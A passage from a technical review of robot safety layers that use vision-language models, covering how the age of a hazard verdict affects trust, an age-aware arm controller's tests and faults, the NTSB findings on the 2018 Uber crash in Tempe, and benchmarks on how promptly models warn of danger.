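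HiPer then adjusts the estimate for each object. Two mugs may both start with an expected stay of two days, but if one never moves and the other moves every second day, HiPer will predict a longer stay for the first. A fixed λ is memoryless, so it gives a mug that has stood in place for a year the same chance of moving tomorrow as one put down this morning. HiPer can also multiply all the rates in a building by a common factor if its occupants move things more or less often than those in the training data. In 116 of 120 simulated sequences of visits, HiPer's probabilities fitted what happened better than those of a fixed-rate filter.

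A VLM can also estimate the rate from a single image. Adkins, Ravisankar and Biswas (2026), in *PreSIST*, give the example of two cars, one at a traffic light and the other in a parking space. Both are stationary cars, but one will leave within tens of seconds and the other may stay for hours. In their method a VLM describes the scene and the object, and a language model then estimates q₂₅ and q₇₅, the times by which a quarter and three quarters of comparable objects would have moved. These two times determine a Weibull curve, a standard description of survival times:

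S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k)

S(t) is the chance that the object is still in place at time t, s sets the time scale, and k describes how the rate of departure changes over time. The rate is constant only if k = 1, which requires q₇₅ to be 4.8 times q₂₅. For a car at a red light, plausible values of q₂₅ and q₇₅ might be 20 s and 60 s. Then k is 1.43, and the rate rises from 0.011 per second after 5 s to 0.033 after 60 s. Running two large models to estimate how long a verdict stays valid would take up much of that time, so Adkins and colleagues also trained a smaller vision model to reproduce the estimates in one pass.

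A constant rate is especially doubtful for hands. Suppose the person at the table spends half the meal eating, with a hand arriving every 10 s on average, and the other half reading, with no hands arriving. The average rate is 0.05 per second, and the formula is nearly right for a verdict 2 s old when averaged over the whole meal. But while the person is eating, the chance that such a verdict has expired is 18%, almost twice what the formula gives. People also respond to the robot, and may reach out just as the gripper approaches their plate.

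Hands come back, too. The persistence filter, the established method for estimating whether an object is still in place, treats anything that vanishes as gone for good, a limitation noted in *Perpetua* (2025). If hands arrive at rate λ and leave at rate μ, the chance that one is present at age a, after a correct "no hand", is

λ/(λ + μ) × (1 − e^(−(λ + μ)a))

If hands arrive at a rate of λ = 0.05 per second and stay for 2 s on average, the probability that a hand is present is 6% when a "no hands" verdict is 2 s old, and it levels off at 9% as the verdict ages. Hands are present 9% of the time overall, so a sufficiently old verdict gives no information about whether one is there now.

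Learned rates depend on good observations. In *Memory for Attention* (2026), a simulated robot fetched objects in 25 indoor scenes and could recheck only a few remembered locations at a time. Using each object's history to choose what to recheck improved performance by 2.4% when 67% of the robot's observations succeeded, but reduced it by 2.8% when only 15% did. None of these systems has estimated a rate for hands on a timescale of seconds, so a robot builder would have to measure one at the actual workplace.

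### Age of information

In communications engineering, the age of information is the time since the sender produced the newest message that the receiver has. If the camera is the sender, the age of a safety verdict is the time since the camera captured the image on which the verdict is based.

*Safe Distributed Control of Multi-Robot Systems with Communication Delays* (Ballotta and Talak, 2024) applies it to teams of robots that avoid collisions by sharing their positions. Each message contains the sender's state, its latest control input and a timestamp. The receiver calculates the message's age from the timestamp, and a neural network uses the age and the old data to predict where the sender is now. A second network, trained together with a learned CBF, adjusts the receiver's motion to avoid the predicted positions.

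Ballotta and Talak simulated discs 0.1 units across in a square with sides of 3 units. Messages took longer when a robot had more neighbours in range. With nine neighbours and one of the medium settings, a message arrived 4.5 time steps late on average, or about 0.14 s. They averaged every test over 100 runs and counted a run as unsafe after a single collision. With instant messages, the simpler of two robot models never collided, even with twice as many robots as in training. A controller that ignored delay became much less safe when messages were late, and adding the predictor recovered a good part of the loss. Performance fell again when crowding made delays longer than those in training. Ballotta and Talak call prediction a serious bottleneck for robots with more complicated motion, and they did not formally verify the learned CBF.

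A predictor can update an old position because a robot's motion follows from its speed and controls. No comparable law predicts when a hand will replace a box, so a predictor can't update an old judgment about what an object is in the same way. The robot can only use the judgment's age to decide how much to distrust it.

Their method also shows why it matters what a robot does when information expires. Robots discard messages older than a set limit to save memory, and a neighbour with no recent messages drops out of the calculation. If no neighbours remain, the safety correction is zero. This keeps the calculation small in simulation, but a robot that applied the same rule to a person at a table would act as if nobody were there once its information about the person expired.

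### A safety distance that grows with age

Age-aware AEGIS, an August 2026 system, becomes more cautious as a verdict gets older. It is unrelated to VLSA-AEGIS, a December 2025 system that adds a CBF safety filter to a VLA policy. Age-aware AEGIS is designed for the Niryo NED3 Pro, a small low-cost arm, with one fixed camera that measures colour and depth. A simple detector finds anything new on the table and draws a circle around it. The arm carries its load around the circle by the shortest path, or waits if there is no way through.

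In the background, a small VLM, FastVLM-0.5B, counts the human hands in the image. From its answers AEGIS maintains a belief p, between 0 and 1, that the intruder is a person. A new verdict moves the belief most of the way toward 1 or 0, but not all the way, because a single answer may be wrong. After that, p drifts toward a cautious prior p₀:

p(a) = p₀ + (p₁ − p₀)e^(−a/τ)

Here p₁ is the belief just after the verdict, a is the verdict's age and τ sets how fast the belief drifts. The curve has the same shape as the one for hands that come and go, but it levels off at a value chosen for caution rather than at a measured frequency. If the detected shape jumps in position or size, it may be a different object, so AEGIS resets the belief to p₀.

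The belief then sets the radius of the circle:

R = r + d + vT_r + p(a)D + b

- r is the radius of the intruder as the camera sees it.
- d is a small clearance for any object.
- vT_r is the distance the intruder can close at speed v during the reaction time T_r.
- D is the extra distance for a person, 80 mm in simulation and 48 mm on the real arm.
- b is a fixed buffer, 25 mm in simulation and 12 mm on the real arm, because no classifier is fully reliable.

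A fresh "no hand" verdict lowers p to about 0.04, which makes the extra distance 3 mm in simulation. With an illustrative prior of 0.6 and τ of 2 s, the distance grows to 32 mm after 2 s and approaches 48 mm if no verdict follows. AEGIS also stops the arm whenever p exceeds a threshold. The prior lies above that threshold, so the arm eventually stops if verdicts stop coming. After a "hand" verdict, p falls toward the prior but never below it, so the arm stays still until a new "no hand" verdict arrives. AlphaAdj, the navigation system described earlier, also becomes conservative when its score is out of date.

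### Two rival rules

The developers compared AEGIS with two simpler ways of setting p. One sets p as if a person were always present, as a light curtain in effect does. The other treats the latest verdict as certain until the next one arrives, as happens when a programmer handles the VLM's output like any other sensor reading.

The first tests used a simplified simulation in which the tool is a point and the intruder a disc. Each scenario was run 250 times with random variations. Two scenarios show the differences between the rules most clearly. In one, a harmless obstacle appears and stays. In the other, the VLM has just cleared the intruder as an object when it becomes a hand, before the next verdict, and it later leaves.

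| Rule | Obstacle that stays | Object that becomes a hand |
|---|---|---|
| Always assume a person | Never delivers | Safest, since waiting costs nothing |
| Trust the latest verdict | Delivers | Less safe than AEGIS if neither has a buffer |
| Age-aware AEGIS | Always delivers | Closer to trusting the latest verdict than to assuming a person |

Only AEGIS had the buffer b in the main comparison, which could have explained its advantage, so the developers repeated the test with equal buffers. AEGIS was significantly safer than trusting the latest verdict when neither rule had a buffer, but the difference disappeared when both had the same one. They attribute this to the wider circle, which keeps the tool moving slowly beside the object for longer and so leaves more time for the object to become a hand.

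This result considerably weakens the case for AEGIS. Adjusting the distance for the verdict's age helps when there is no other margin, but a robot builder would normally include a fixed margin, and that margin alone removed the difference in this test. AEGIS still has an advantage over any fixed belief p, which either always stops the arm near an intruder or never does. Because its belief changes as the verdict ages, AEGIS can let the arm pass after a fresh verdict and stop it when the verdict gets old.

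The developers then simulated the full six-joint arm 30 times per rule. AEGIS, again the only rule with the buffer, kept a person-sized distance from the intruder more often than the rule that uses the latest verdict. The two rules completed deliveries equally often.

### Eleven runs on the real arm

The developers made 13 runs on the real arm with a box in its path and analysed 11 of them. They had to reduce the distance for a person from the 10 cm used in simulation, because at 10 cm every rule, including AEGIS, would only have waited.

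The arm that always assumed the intruder was a person never moved during the 1,563 control cycles with the intruder present. The arm that trusted the latest verdict completed its delivery in all six of its runs, but in one of them the tool ended up inside the detected outline of the box. With AEGIS, the tool stayed clear of the box in three runs, and the arm completed its delivery in two of them. In the third, the arm did not put its load down because the box was too close to the destination.

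The incursion happened after the detector stopped detecting the box for four control cycles, and had little to do with an old safety judgment. The arm resumed its straight path, and by the time the box was detected again, the tool was already inside the outline. The AEGIS runs had such dropouts too, but a wider circle may have compensated for them, or none may have come at a bad moment. A rule that fails in one run out of six would still get through three runs without a failure 58% of the time.

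In the logs of one AEGIS run, the circle's radius was 158 mm after a "hand" verdict and 56 mm after a fresh "no hand" verdict a few seconds later. The belief can account for at most 48 mm of that difference, so the detected outline or the reaction allowance must have changed as well.

In a separate demonstration, the operator alternately put a box and a hand in the arm's path during a single carry. The arm went around the box, and it stood still in all six periods when the VLM reported a hand. This is good evidence that the VLM's judgment can select the right behaviour for an intruder that stays in view.

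### From hand to stop

To measure the reaction time, the developers had the arm sweep slowly while a VLM on a remote server judged the live images. A separate skin-colour detector running at 30 Hz recorded when a hand entered the workspace. They timed everything with one clock and counted the arm as stopped when its joints moved by less than 2 milliradians, about a tenth of a degree. The test produced 109 verdicts.

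The delay consisted of the wait for a "hand" verdict and the time the arm then took to finish its current command, since it accepts no new command until the current one ends. The arm must also finish its current command before it can act on a geometric check, and that wait is about 10,000 times as long as the time needed to compute the check.

In one trial, the arm held still for a hand for 35 s, and the log recorded 127 control cycles, fewer than four per second. The control layer should have been fast, but on this arm it was slow regardless of what the VLM did. A hand moving at 1.6 m/s covers 0.44 m in one of these cycles, far more than the extra 48 mm that AEGIS allows for a person.

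The AEGIS runs used a VLM on a laptop-class chip beside the arm. It answered in under half a second, about ten times faster than the remote VLMs. The developers conclude that geometric checks should handle moving intruders and that the VLM should adjust the response to conditions that last long enough for it to judge them.

### Faults in the clock and the guarantee

AEGIS depends on knowing the age of each verdict, but its software timestamped verdicts when the VLM returned them instead of when the camera captured the image. Every age was therefore too short by the VLM's latency, which made the circle too small after a "no hand" verdict. The developers calculate that the buffer did not fully cover the worst case. They note that changing one line of code would correct the error, but none of the reported runs included that change.

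Other faults can also let the arm move when it should stop. If the software cannot read the VLM's answer as a number, it counts zero hands. If the monitoring program crashes, the controller keeps using the previous verdict. The monitor's initial verdict is "object", so a rule meant to stop the arm when no verdict exists never applies. Because the VLM counts hands, the system treats a forearm as an object when the hand is out of view. The VLM classified all 20 test images correctly, but the developers had used the same 20 images to choose the model and the wording of the question.

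The developers also proved that the tool keeps its full distance from a person, on the condition that p never falls below some minimum p_min while a person is present and the arm may move. The buffer then has to make up the rest of the distance:

b ≥ (1 − p_min)D

For the guarantee to hold with the buffers used in the tests, p_min would have to be 0.69 in simulation and 0.75 on the real arm. But a fresh "no hand" verdict lowers p to 0.04, and p is still close to that value if a hand then takes the object's place without triggering a reset. Covering this case would take a buffer of 77 mm in simulation and 46 mm on the arm, three to four times the size of those used, so the guarantee did not apply to the physical runs. Buffers that large would equal 96% of the extra distance for a person, so the circle would hardly shrink after a "no hand" verdict, and AEGIS would behave almost exactly like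 the rule that always assumes a person.

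## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber automated test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 s before impact, but its software kept changing its classification of her and never braked. The car had no VLM, but the crash shows what can happen when a machine has to identify an obstacle before responding to it.

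The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed those seconds from the car's logs. The main sources are the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and its technical companion on the software, *Vehicle Automation Report*.

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance), eight radars and eleven cameras. It was driving itself along a test route at about 45 mph (20 m/s). An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed.

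### The last 5.6 seconds

"Other" was the software's label for an unknown object.

| Time to impact | Label | Predicted path | Vehicle action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle (from radar) | None | Continues at 44 mph |
| 5.2 s | Other (from lidar) | Stationary | Continues at 45 mph |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary | Continues |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Continues |
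| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | Plans to slow for a right turn ahead |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary | Continues at 45 mph |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Continues |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her on the right, at 44 mph |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognizes an emergency and withholds braking, at 43 mph |
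| 0.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown, at about 40 mph |
| 0.02 s | – | – | Operator turns the wheel, which disengages the software, at 39 mph |

The small loss of speed before the alarm came from the planned turn. The operator braked 0.7 s after the impact.

Some of these details differ from the NTSB's 2018 *Preliminary Report*, which put the first detection at about 6 s before impact and the recognition of an emergency at 1.3 s. It also described the system as not designed to alert the operator. The final report corrects this, stating that the system did sound an alarm, but only 0.2 s before impact.

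### How relabelling hid the crossing

The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history, the list of places where the sensors had already detected it, and from a goal that came with its label. For example, a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally get the goal of continuing along that lane.

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded Herzberg's tracking history and treated her as a new object with no past positions. It then usually predicted that she would stay where she was. The lane widths in the final report imply that she crossed about 9 m of road in those 5.6 s, or 1.6 m/s. Two positions a second apart would have shown her moving sideways much too fast for a vehicle or bicycle keeping to its lane.

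Even keeping the history might not have been enough. The software labeled her a bicycle from 2.6 s to 1.5 s before impact, long enough to build up a second of history. It still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, apparently because it gave the goal more weight than her measured movement.

The design also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. According to the final report, the software could label them as pedestrians but gave them no goal. It could predict that they would cross only from their measured velocity, and only while it kept labelling them as pedestrians, which it never did for Herzberg. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported, contrary to the final report, that the software could not label anyone a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk.

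The software also assigned no goal to objects labelled "other". It treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way. As a result, 1.5 s before impact, when Herzberg was partly in the car's lane, the software planned to pass her on the right, the direction in which she was walking. Three tenths of a second later, that plan was no longer possible.

Uber had good reason to expect pedestrians to cross between crosswalks. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing this way, and the company trained operators for the situation. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed this foreseeable risk.

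### One second without braking

Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. When it detected an emergency, it withheld braking for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression. The software used that second to check whether the hazard was real and look for another path, unless the operator took over first. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber told investigators that it added the delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

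If the danger remained after that second, the software checked whether braking within its limits would prevent the collision. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded the alarm and began to slow the car gradually. It would not brake hard merely to make the impact less severe.

When the one-second wait began, an emergency by definition already required more braking than the system permitted. If the obstacle stayed on course, the required braking could only increase during the wait. The software could therefore brake hard only if the hazard eased during that second. If the emergency persisted, avoiding a collision depended on the operator.

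When the delay began, the car was 21 to 22 m from the point of impact. Police measured the car's braking at the site at 0.92 g, or 9 m/s², which would stop it from 43 mph in about 21 m. Immediate full braking would therefore have stopped the car at roughly the point of impact. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, but any collision would have been much slower than 39 mph.

Removing the delay alone would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph, though. The software could increase braking no faster than 5 m/s³, so it needed 1.4 s to reach its maximum of 7 m/s², and the emergency began only 1.2 s before impact.

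### The brakes Uber switched off

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both were off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered these features incompatible with Uber's driving system because the radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritize conflicting commands.

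Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active, in 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and angle. The system warned the driver 2.5 s before impact and braked 1.4 s before impact. The car avoided her in 17 variations, often because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates the system's performance. But Thatcham Research, a British test centre, got a similar result on a closed course, using the same model of car and a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

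The NTSB accepted that Uber had a technical reason for switching off the Volvo system, but criticized the company for removing this layer of protection without replacing all of its functions.

### The operator and the company

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down toward it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She last looked down about 6 s before the crash and looked up about 1 s before it.

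The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 s to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. The estimate is conservative because investigators subtracted the full 2.1 s the car needs to stop. A car braking steadily to a stop covers half the distance it would have covered in that time at its original speed, so a driver could have started braking about a second later and still stopped in time.

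The NTSB named three failures by Uber as contributing causes: it inadequately assessed safety risks, oversaw its operators ineffectively, and lacked measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a system that rarely fails. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. It had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely reviewed the video. The NTSB also listed as contributing causes Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated-vehicle testing.

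NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt called the actions of both the software and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem, the ineffective safety culture" at the meeting that adopted the report, according to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019). The NTSB does not determine legal liability. *What's my role?* (2024), an analysis of responsibility for AI-based systems, reports that prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and that the company settled with Herzberg's family out of court.

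### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed most of the features relevant to the crash.

| Feature | At the time of the crash | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking history when the label changes | Discarded | Kept |
| Pedestrian away from a crosswalk | No goal | May have the goal of crossing |
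| Response to an emergency | Braking withheld for 1 s | No suppression |
| Collision that braking cannot prevent | Alarm and gradual slowdown | Hard braking to reduce the impact |
| Limit on how fast braking builds up | 5 m/s³ | 20 m/s³ |
| Volvo warning and braking | Off during automated driving | On |
| People in the car | One operator | Two, with a camera that checks the driver's attention |

With the faster build-up of 20 m/s³, the software reaches a deceleration of 7 m/s² in 0.35 s. If it had started braking this way 1.2 s before the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph instead of 35 mph.

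Uber reported no increase in false alarms or needless hard braking after it removed the suppression. The result is encouraging, but it comes from driving a short loop at 25 mph, so it is weak evidence about traffic at 45 mph.

Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. This version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian when she was 88 m away, 4.5 s before the original time of impact, and began braking more than 4 s before impact. This tested the software on the crash that had prompted many of its changes. Because the new version labelled her correctly, the simulation did not show how the car would behave if the label kept changing.

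### Comparison with VLM safety layers

Like the Uber car in Tempe, some robots that use VLMs wait for a settled label before they respond. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents HD-Guard, a monitor for household robots in which a small VLM marks each camera frame green, yellow or red. Red stops the robot. Yellow means the small model is unsure, so HD-Guard queries a larger VLM, but it doesn't stop the robot until the larger model confirms a hazard or the small one changes its answer to red. HD-Guard's average latency was 3.10 s.

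A delay meant to filter out false alarms is also common. *AgenticJevNav* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a walking robot with an onboard detector that runs about six times a second. By default, the detector has to find an object of the same class in two frames before it stops the robot. This adds only about a sixth of a second if the label is stable. If the label changed with every frame, the object would never pass this test, although simple checks on image position might still catch it. The robot treats a missing or outdated result more cautiously than a changing label, because it refuses to walk forward without a current result.

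Waiting for a safety check is much safer if the robot has not started to move. *LEASH* (2026), a system of safety checks for robots directed by AI agents, has a model score each action before it begins. With a general-purpose model, each check took about 20 s in early tests, but the action could not start during the check. A car already travelling at 45 mph cannot wait as safely, because it keeps moving toward whatever is ahead.

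The Uber crash differs from the VLM case in what caused the delay. Uber's software revised its judgment about every tenth of a second and detected Herzberg from 107 m away, but it took 4.4 s to recognize an emergency because its labels and predictions were wrong. A faster computer running the same rules might only have produced wrong labels more often. The danger with a VLM is that a correct answer arrives too late, and the crash provides no evidence about how often that happens.

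A VLM would also have had less time than the 5.6 s suggests, because the early information came from radar and lidar, which located an object without establishing what it was. Herzberg was wearing dark clothes at night and becomes visible in the car's forward-camera video only about 2 s before impact. Full braking had to begin about 1.1 s before impact, which left 0.9 s for a judgment. A VLM with a latency of 0.4 s and one judgment per second would have met that deadline about half the time, even if it had recognized her in the first image that showed her.

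That supports the limited lesson that a machine should restrain its motion for an object on a possible collision course even before identifying it. Stopping would have been much easier if the car had acted early. Based on the NTSB's speeds and distances, stopping short of Herzberg would have required steady braking of 1.8 m/s² from the first detection, 2.7 m/s² from the moment she entered the next lane, about 4 m/s² from when the software first labelled her a bicycle, and between 8 and 9 m/s² by the time it recognized an emergency. *Fast or Accurate?* (2022), a paper on the governance of automated vehicles, similarly argues that, with no other cars on the road, slowing down to resolve the uncertainty would probably have been safe and would quite likely have saved her life.

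Needless braking is also risky. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's automated cars were in 37 other crashes and incidents, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB doesn't say whether unexpected braking played a part in any of them. But gentle braking is less likely than an emergency stop to surprise the driver behind, and it is easy to undo. One second of braking at 2 m/s² slows a car by about 4.5 mph, which it can regain once the object proves harmless.

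## Hazards that arise fast and can be recognized only by their meaning

In Tempe, distance and speed alone were reason enough for the car to brake, but they don't reveal every hazard. A robot that is allowed to work close to boxes has to detect when the object beside its gripper is a hand, and it may have very little time to do so.

### Four kinds of hazard

Which layer can prevent a harm depends on the available time and on whether geometry alone reveals the danger.

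| | Distance, speed or force reveals it | Only its meaning reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | A person walks toward the arm from across a large room | The robot puts a sealed container in a microwave |
| Fast | A person beside the arm turns and steps into its path | A hand takes the place of the box beside the gripper |

Either layer can stop the arm for the person crossing the room. The fast layer can handle the sudden step using distance alone, but the microwave hazard requires the semantic layer because a distance sensor registers nothing unusual. Pu and colleagues argue that hazards that require this much reasoning often develop slowly. In their microwave example, the monitor stopped the robot 1.9 s after the moment annotators marked as the point of no return, but Pu and colleagues think the accident was still preventable.

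Only the hand that replaces the box defeats both layers, because the distance is unchanged and the verdict "box" is still in use.

Whether a hazard counts as fast depends on the robot. If the VLM has a latency of 0.4 s and starts one judgment per second, and the arm stops in 0.3 s, a hazard is fast when it allows less than 1.7 s. With ten judgments per second, the threshold falls to 0.8 s. Whether a hazard can be recognized only by its meaning depends on the robot's settings. A fast layer that kept as far from every object as from a person would stop for the hand without recognizing it, but it would also stop for the box.

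*ReactHuman* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) simulated sudden household events in which the right reaction depends on the object. For instance, a robot should catch a slipping plate but dodge a falling knife. Each of seven VLMs saw about 0.6 s of video. The simulation then froze until the model returned a plan for walking and moving the hands, so slow answers were not penalized. The models still mishandled about one hazard in three. In the scenes that called for dodging, 35.9% of decisions broke a safety rule, usually because the plan left the robot standing still.

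A robot that dodged everything would choose the right action in only 51% of these scenes, but it would never break the benchmark's safety rules, which penalize catching something dangerous or standing still. The safest of the seven models followed those rules in 88.2% of its decisions. Even in these scenes, then, dodging whatever moves would keep the robot safe, and the model's judgment would mainly help it catch objects such as plates before they break.

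### Splitting a hazard into slow and fast parts

Many hazards that neither layer seems able to catch have a slow part that a VLM can judge in advance and a fast part that a simple sensor can detect.

A child's reach for the handle of a hot pan may take half a second, far too little time for a VLM to respond. But the child has probably been in the kitchen for a while, and the handle has been sticking out since somebody put the pan there. Once the VLM has flagged both the child and the handle, the fast layer only has to detect that something is moving toward the stove, without identifying it as a hand.

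Without the slow part, this cue would be useless, because a cook reaches toward the stove all the time. If something moves toward the stove 30 times an hour and a child is present a tenth of the time, applying the cue only when a child is there cuts alarms from 30 an hour to about 3. The slow part also allows a better response than stopping the arm, which helps the child only if the robot is moving the pan. If the slow part detects the child early, the robot can turn the handle inward.

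The split fails if the child runs in and reaches straight for the pan. Running from a doorway 3 m away takes 1.9 s at 1.6 m/s. The VLM described above needs up to 1.4 s to report the child, which can leave only half a second to respond. If the child was behind the counter all along, there may be no slow sign.

Suppose a glass tips over and water runs toward a live socket. A slow model could notice the hazard beforehand by seeing a full glass on the same worktop as a power strip. Whether there is also a fast cue depends on who tips the glass. If the robot is carrying it, the joint angles show the tilt and a force sensor in the wrist registers the loss of weight within milliseconds. If somebody's elbow knocks it over, a depth camera may pick up the falling glass but will hardly detect a thin film of water or the direction it is flowing. The best fast protection is then a residual-current device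 outside the robot, which cuts the power when current leaks to earth and doesn't need to recognize the spill.

There is almost no early warning that a person will stumble toward the arm, except perhaps a wet floor or a loose rug. The stumble itself gives a strong geometric cue, because a body is approaching quickly, and the arm should stop whether the person is falling or walking. The difficulty is the speed of the fall. If a person 1.7 m tall topples like a rigid pole, the head is moving at about 2.6 m/s by the time the body has tilted 30°, so a separation distance that assumes 1.6 m/s would be too short. Meaning matters mostly for what the arm is holding, which a VLM can judge beforehand. For example, a robot holding a knife can keep the blade pointing down whenever someone is near.

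A hand that appears in place of the box also has a slow sign, because someone must be sitting within reach. The robot could stop using its smaller margin for boxes whenever a person is at the table, but it would then work more slowly for the whole meal. Some hazards have no usable sign of either kind. Li and colleagues' ReactHuman scenes include a steel apple that looks harmless and can be recognized as heavy only from how it moves. None of the models' 280 decisions about such disguised objects included any doubt about the object's material or weight.

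### Too early, too late or not at all

Splitting a hazard helps only if the VLM recognizes the slow part early enough to be useful. Researchers have tested this mainly with videos of accidents.

Pu and colleagues built HomeSafe-Bench, a test of 438 generated or simulated videos in which a household robot is about to cause harm. Annotators marked when the robot's motion first pointed toward danger, when harm became very likely (the point of no return) and when it occurred. A warning earns full marks if it comes after the first sign of danger and at least 200 ms before the point of no return. Later warnings earn less. Regrouping the published results separates models that failed to recognize the danger from those that recognized it too late.

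| Model | Too early | In time | Too late | No warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 54% | 22% | 21% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67% | 15% | 12% | 6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 38% | 14% | 23% | 25% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 11% | 7% | 33% | 49% |

InternVL had the best overall score of the models tested, but more than half of its warnings came before there was any sign of danger. Qwen3-VL-4B seldom warned too early, but it missed nearly half of the hazards. Some of the early warnings may have been reasonable, since annotators disagreed by an average of 1.1 s about when the danger first showed, and by 0.6 s about the deadline, before they settled their differences.

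Every HomeSafe-Bench video contains a hazard, so the test cannot measure how often a model would stop a robot unnecessarily. *PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also includes safe videos. Of its 740 clips from homes, roads, factories and care facilities, 481 lead to an accident and 259 don't. Annotators marked the first frame that justified a warning (the risk start) and the frame in which the accident began. For every 0.3 s of video, a model received the latest 3 s of frames and its own notes on earlier footage, then decided whether to warn. To succeed, its first warning had to name the right danger and come after the risk start but at least 1 s before the accident.

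Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of 13 models, succeeding in 20.0% of the accident videos. It warned at some point before the final second in 93.6% of them, but in 63% its first warning came before the risk started. The other models were no better at timing, with first warnings inside the permitted window in 9% to 31% of videos. The more sensitive models mainly replaced missed accidents with premature warnings.

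Claude Opus 4.7 did much better on home and surveillance footage than on dashcam footage. It timed its first warning correctly in 56.2% of the home and surveillance accident videos and raised a false alarm in 22.7% of the safe ones, compared with 6.2% and 81.9% for dashcam videos. Zhao and colleagues suggest that danger in a home tends to look unusual, like an infant climbing over a crib rail, whereas the seconds before a collision look like ordinary traffic. This is mildly encouraging for household robots, since the part of a hazard that develops slowly is often an unusual scene. But the median time from risk start to accident was also much longer in the home-camera clips, at 11.9 s compared with 2.5 s in the dashcam clips, which makes a warning easier to time correctly.

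Training a model to speak unprompted does not by itself solve the timing problem. Cui, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention*, tested several such models on dashcam clips in which a collision was imminent. Of the two specialized models, JoyVL gave no warning in 79% of the windows in which one was due, and MMDuet2 gave no warning in any of them. GPT-5.6 Luna, a general-purpose model, missed 37%.

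MMDuet2 gave no valid warnings. JoyVL often warned too soon, so its score rose from 19.7 to 50.6 out of 100 when Cui and colleagues also gave credit for early warnings. They suspect that the specialized models learned to stay silent too often because silence is correct at most moments in their training videos. When they trained a small model on data that included 600 accident examples and gave more weight to the rare moments when it should speak, its score with credit for early warnings rose from 41.8 to 87.6. Without that credit, its score rose only from 30.9 to 32.9, so the model had mostly learned to warn sooner.

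A model may be better at explaining an accident afterwards than at recognizing it as it happens. For the video part of the ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark, described in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) generated 287 clips of 5 to 10 s from injury reports by US hospitals. They asked each model for the last moment at which an intervention could have prevented the injury and compared its answer with those of human raters. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 s on average, and by no more than 0.5 s in 56% of clips. A walking person covers 1.2 m in 0.75 s. The models also judged the clips in hindsight, so a good answer doesn't establish that a model would have raised the alarm while the accident was still developing.

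### Adding the computing time

None of these four video tests includes computing time in its main scores. They time each warning by its point in the video, however long the model took to produce it. By contrast, Xu and colleagues' simulation keeps running while the model computes, and collisions rose twelvefold.

Zhao and colleagues measured computing time separately in May 2026. The fastest of their models, GPT-5.4 mini, took a median of 3.5 s per answer through its online service. Across all models, first warnings that fell between the start of the risk and the accident came a median of 1.7 s before the accident. Adding 3.5 s of computing time would put the median warning 1.8 s after the accident. In half of the accident videos, the accident happens 3.0 s or less after the risk starts, so a model that took 3.5 s to answer would be too late in at least half of them, even if it recognized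 every danger in its first frame.

These large models write out a reason, a recommended action and notes for the next round. The hand-counting VLM in age-aware AEGIS answered in under half a second. That would be fast enough for every window in PaSBench-Video, the shortest of which is 1.3 s, but counting hands wouldn't reveal most of the dangers in those videos.

### Recognizing danger without reacting

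A timely judgment does little good unless it changes what the machine does. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) inserted a pedestrian or a stationary car into images of real driving scenes, at a point the moving car would reach within 0.5 to 2 s. The only other change was the object's shadow, so any difference between a model's plans for the original and edited scenes was a reaction to the object. An ordinary object detector found the inserted objects in 99.3% of the front-camera images.

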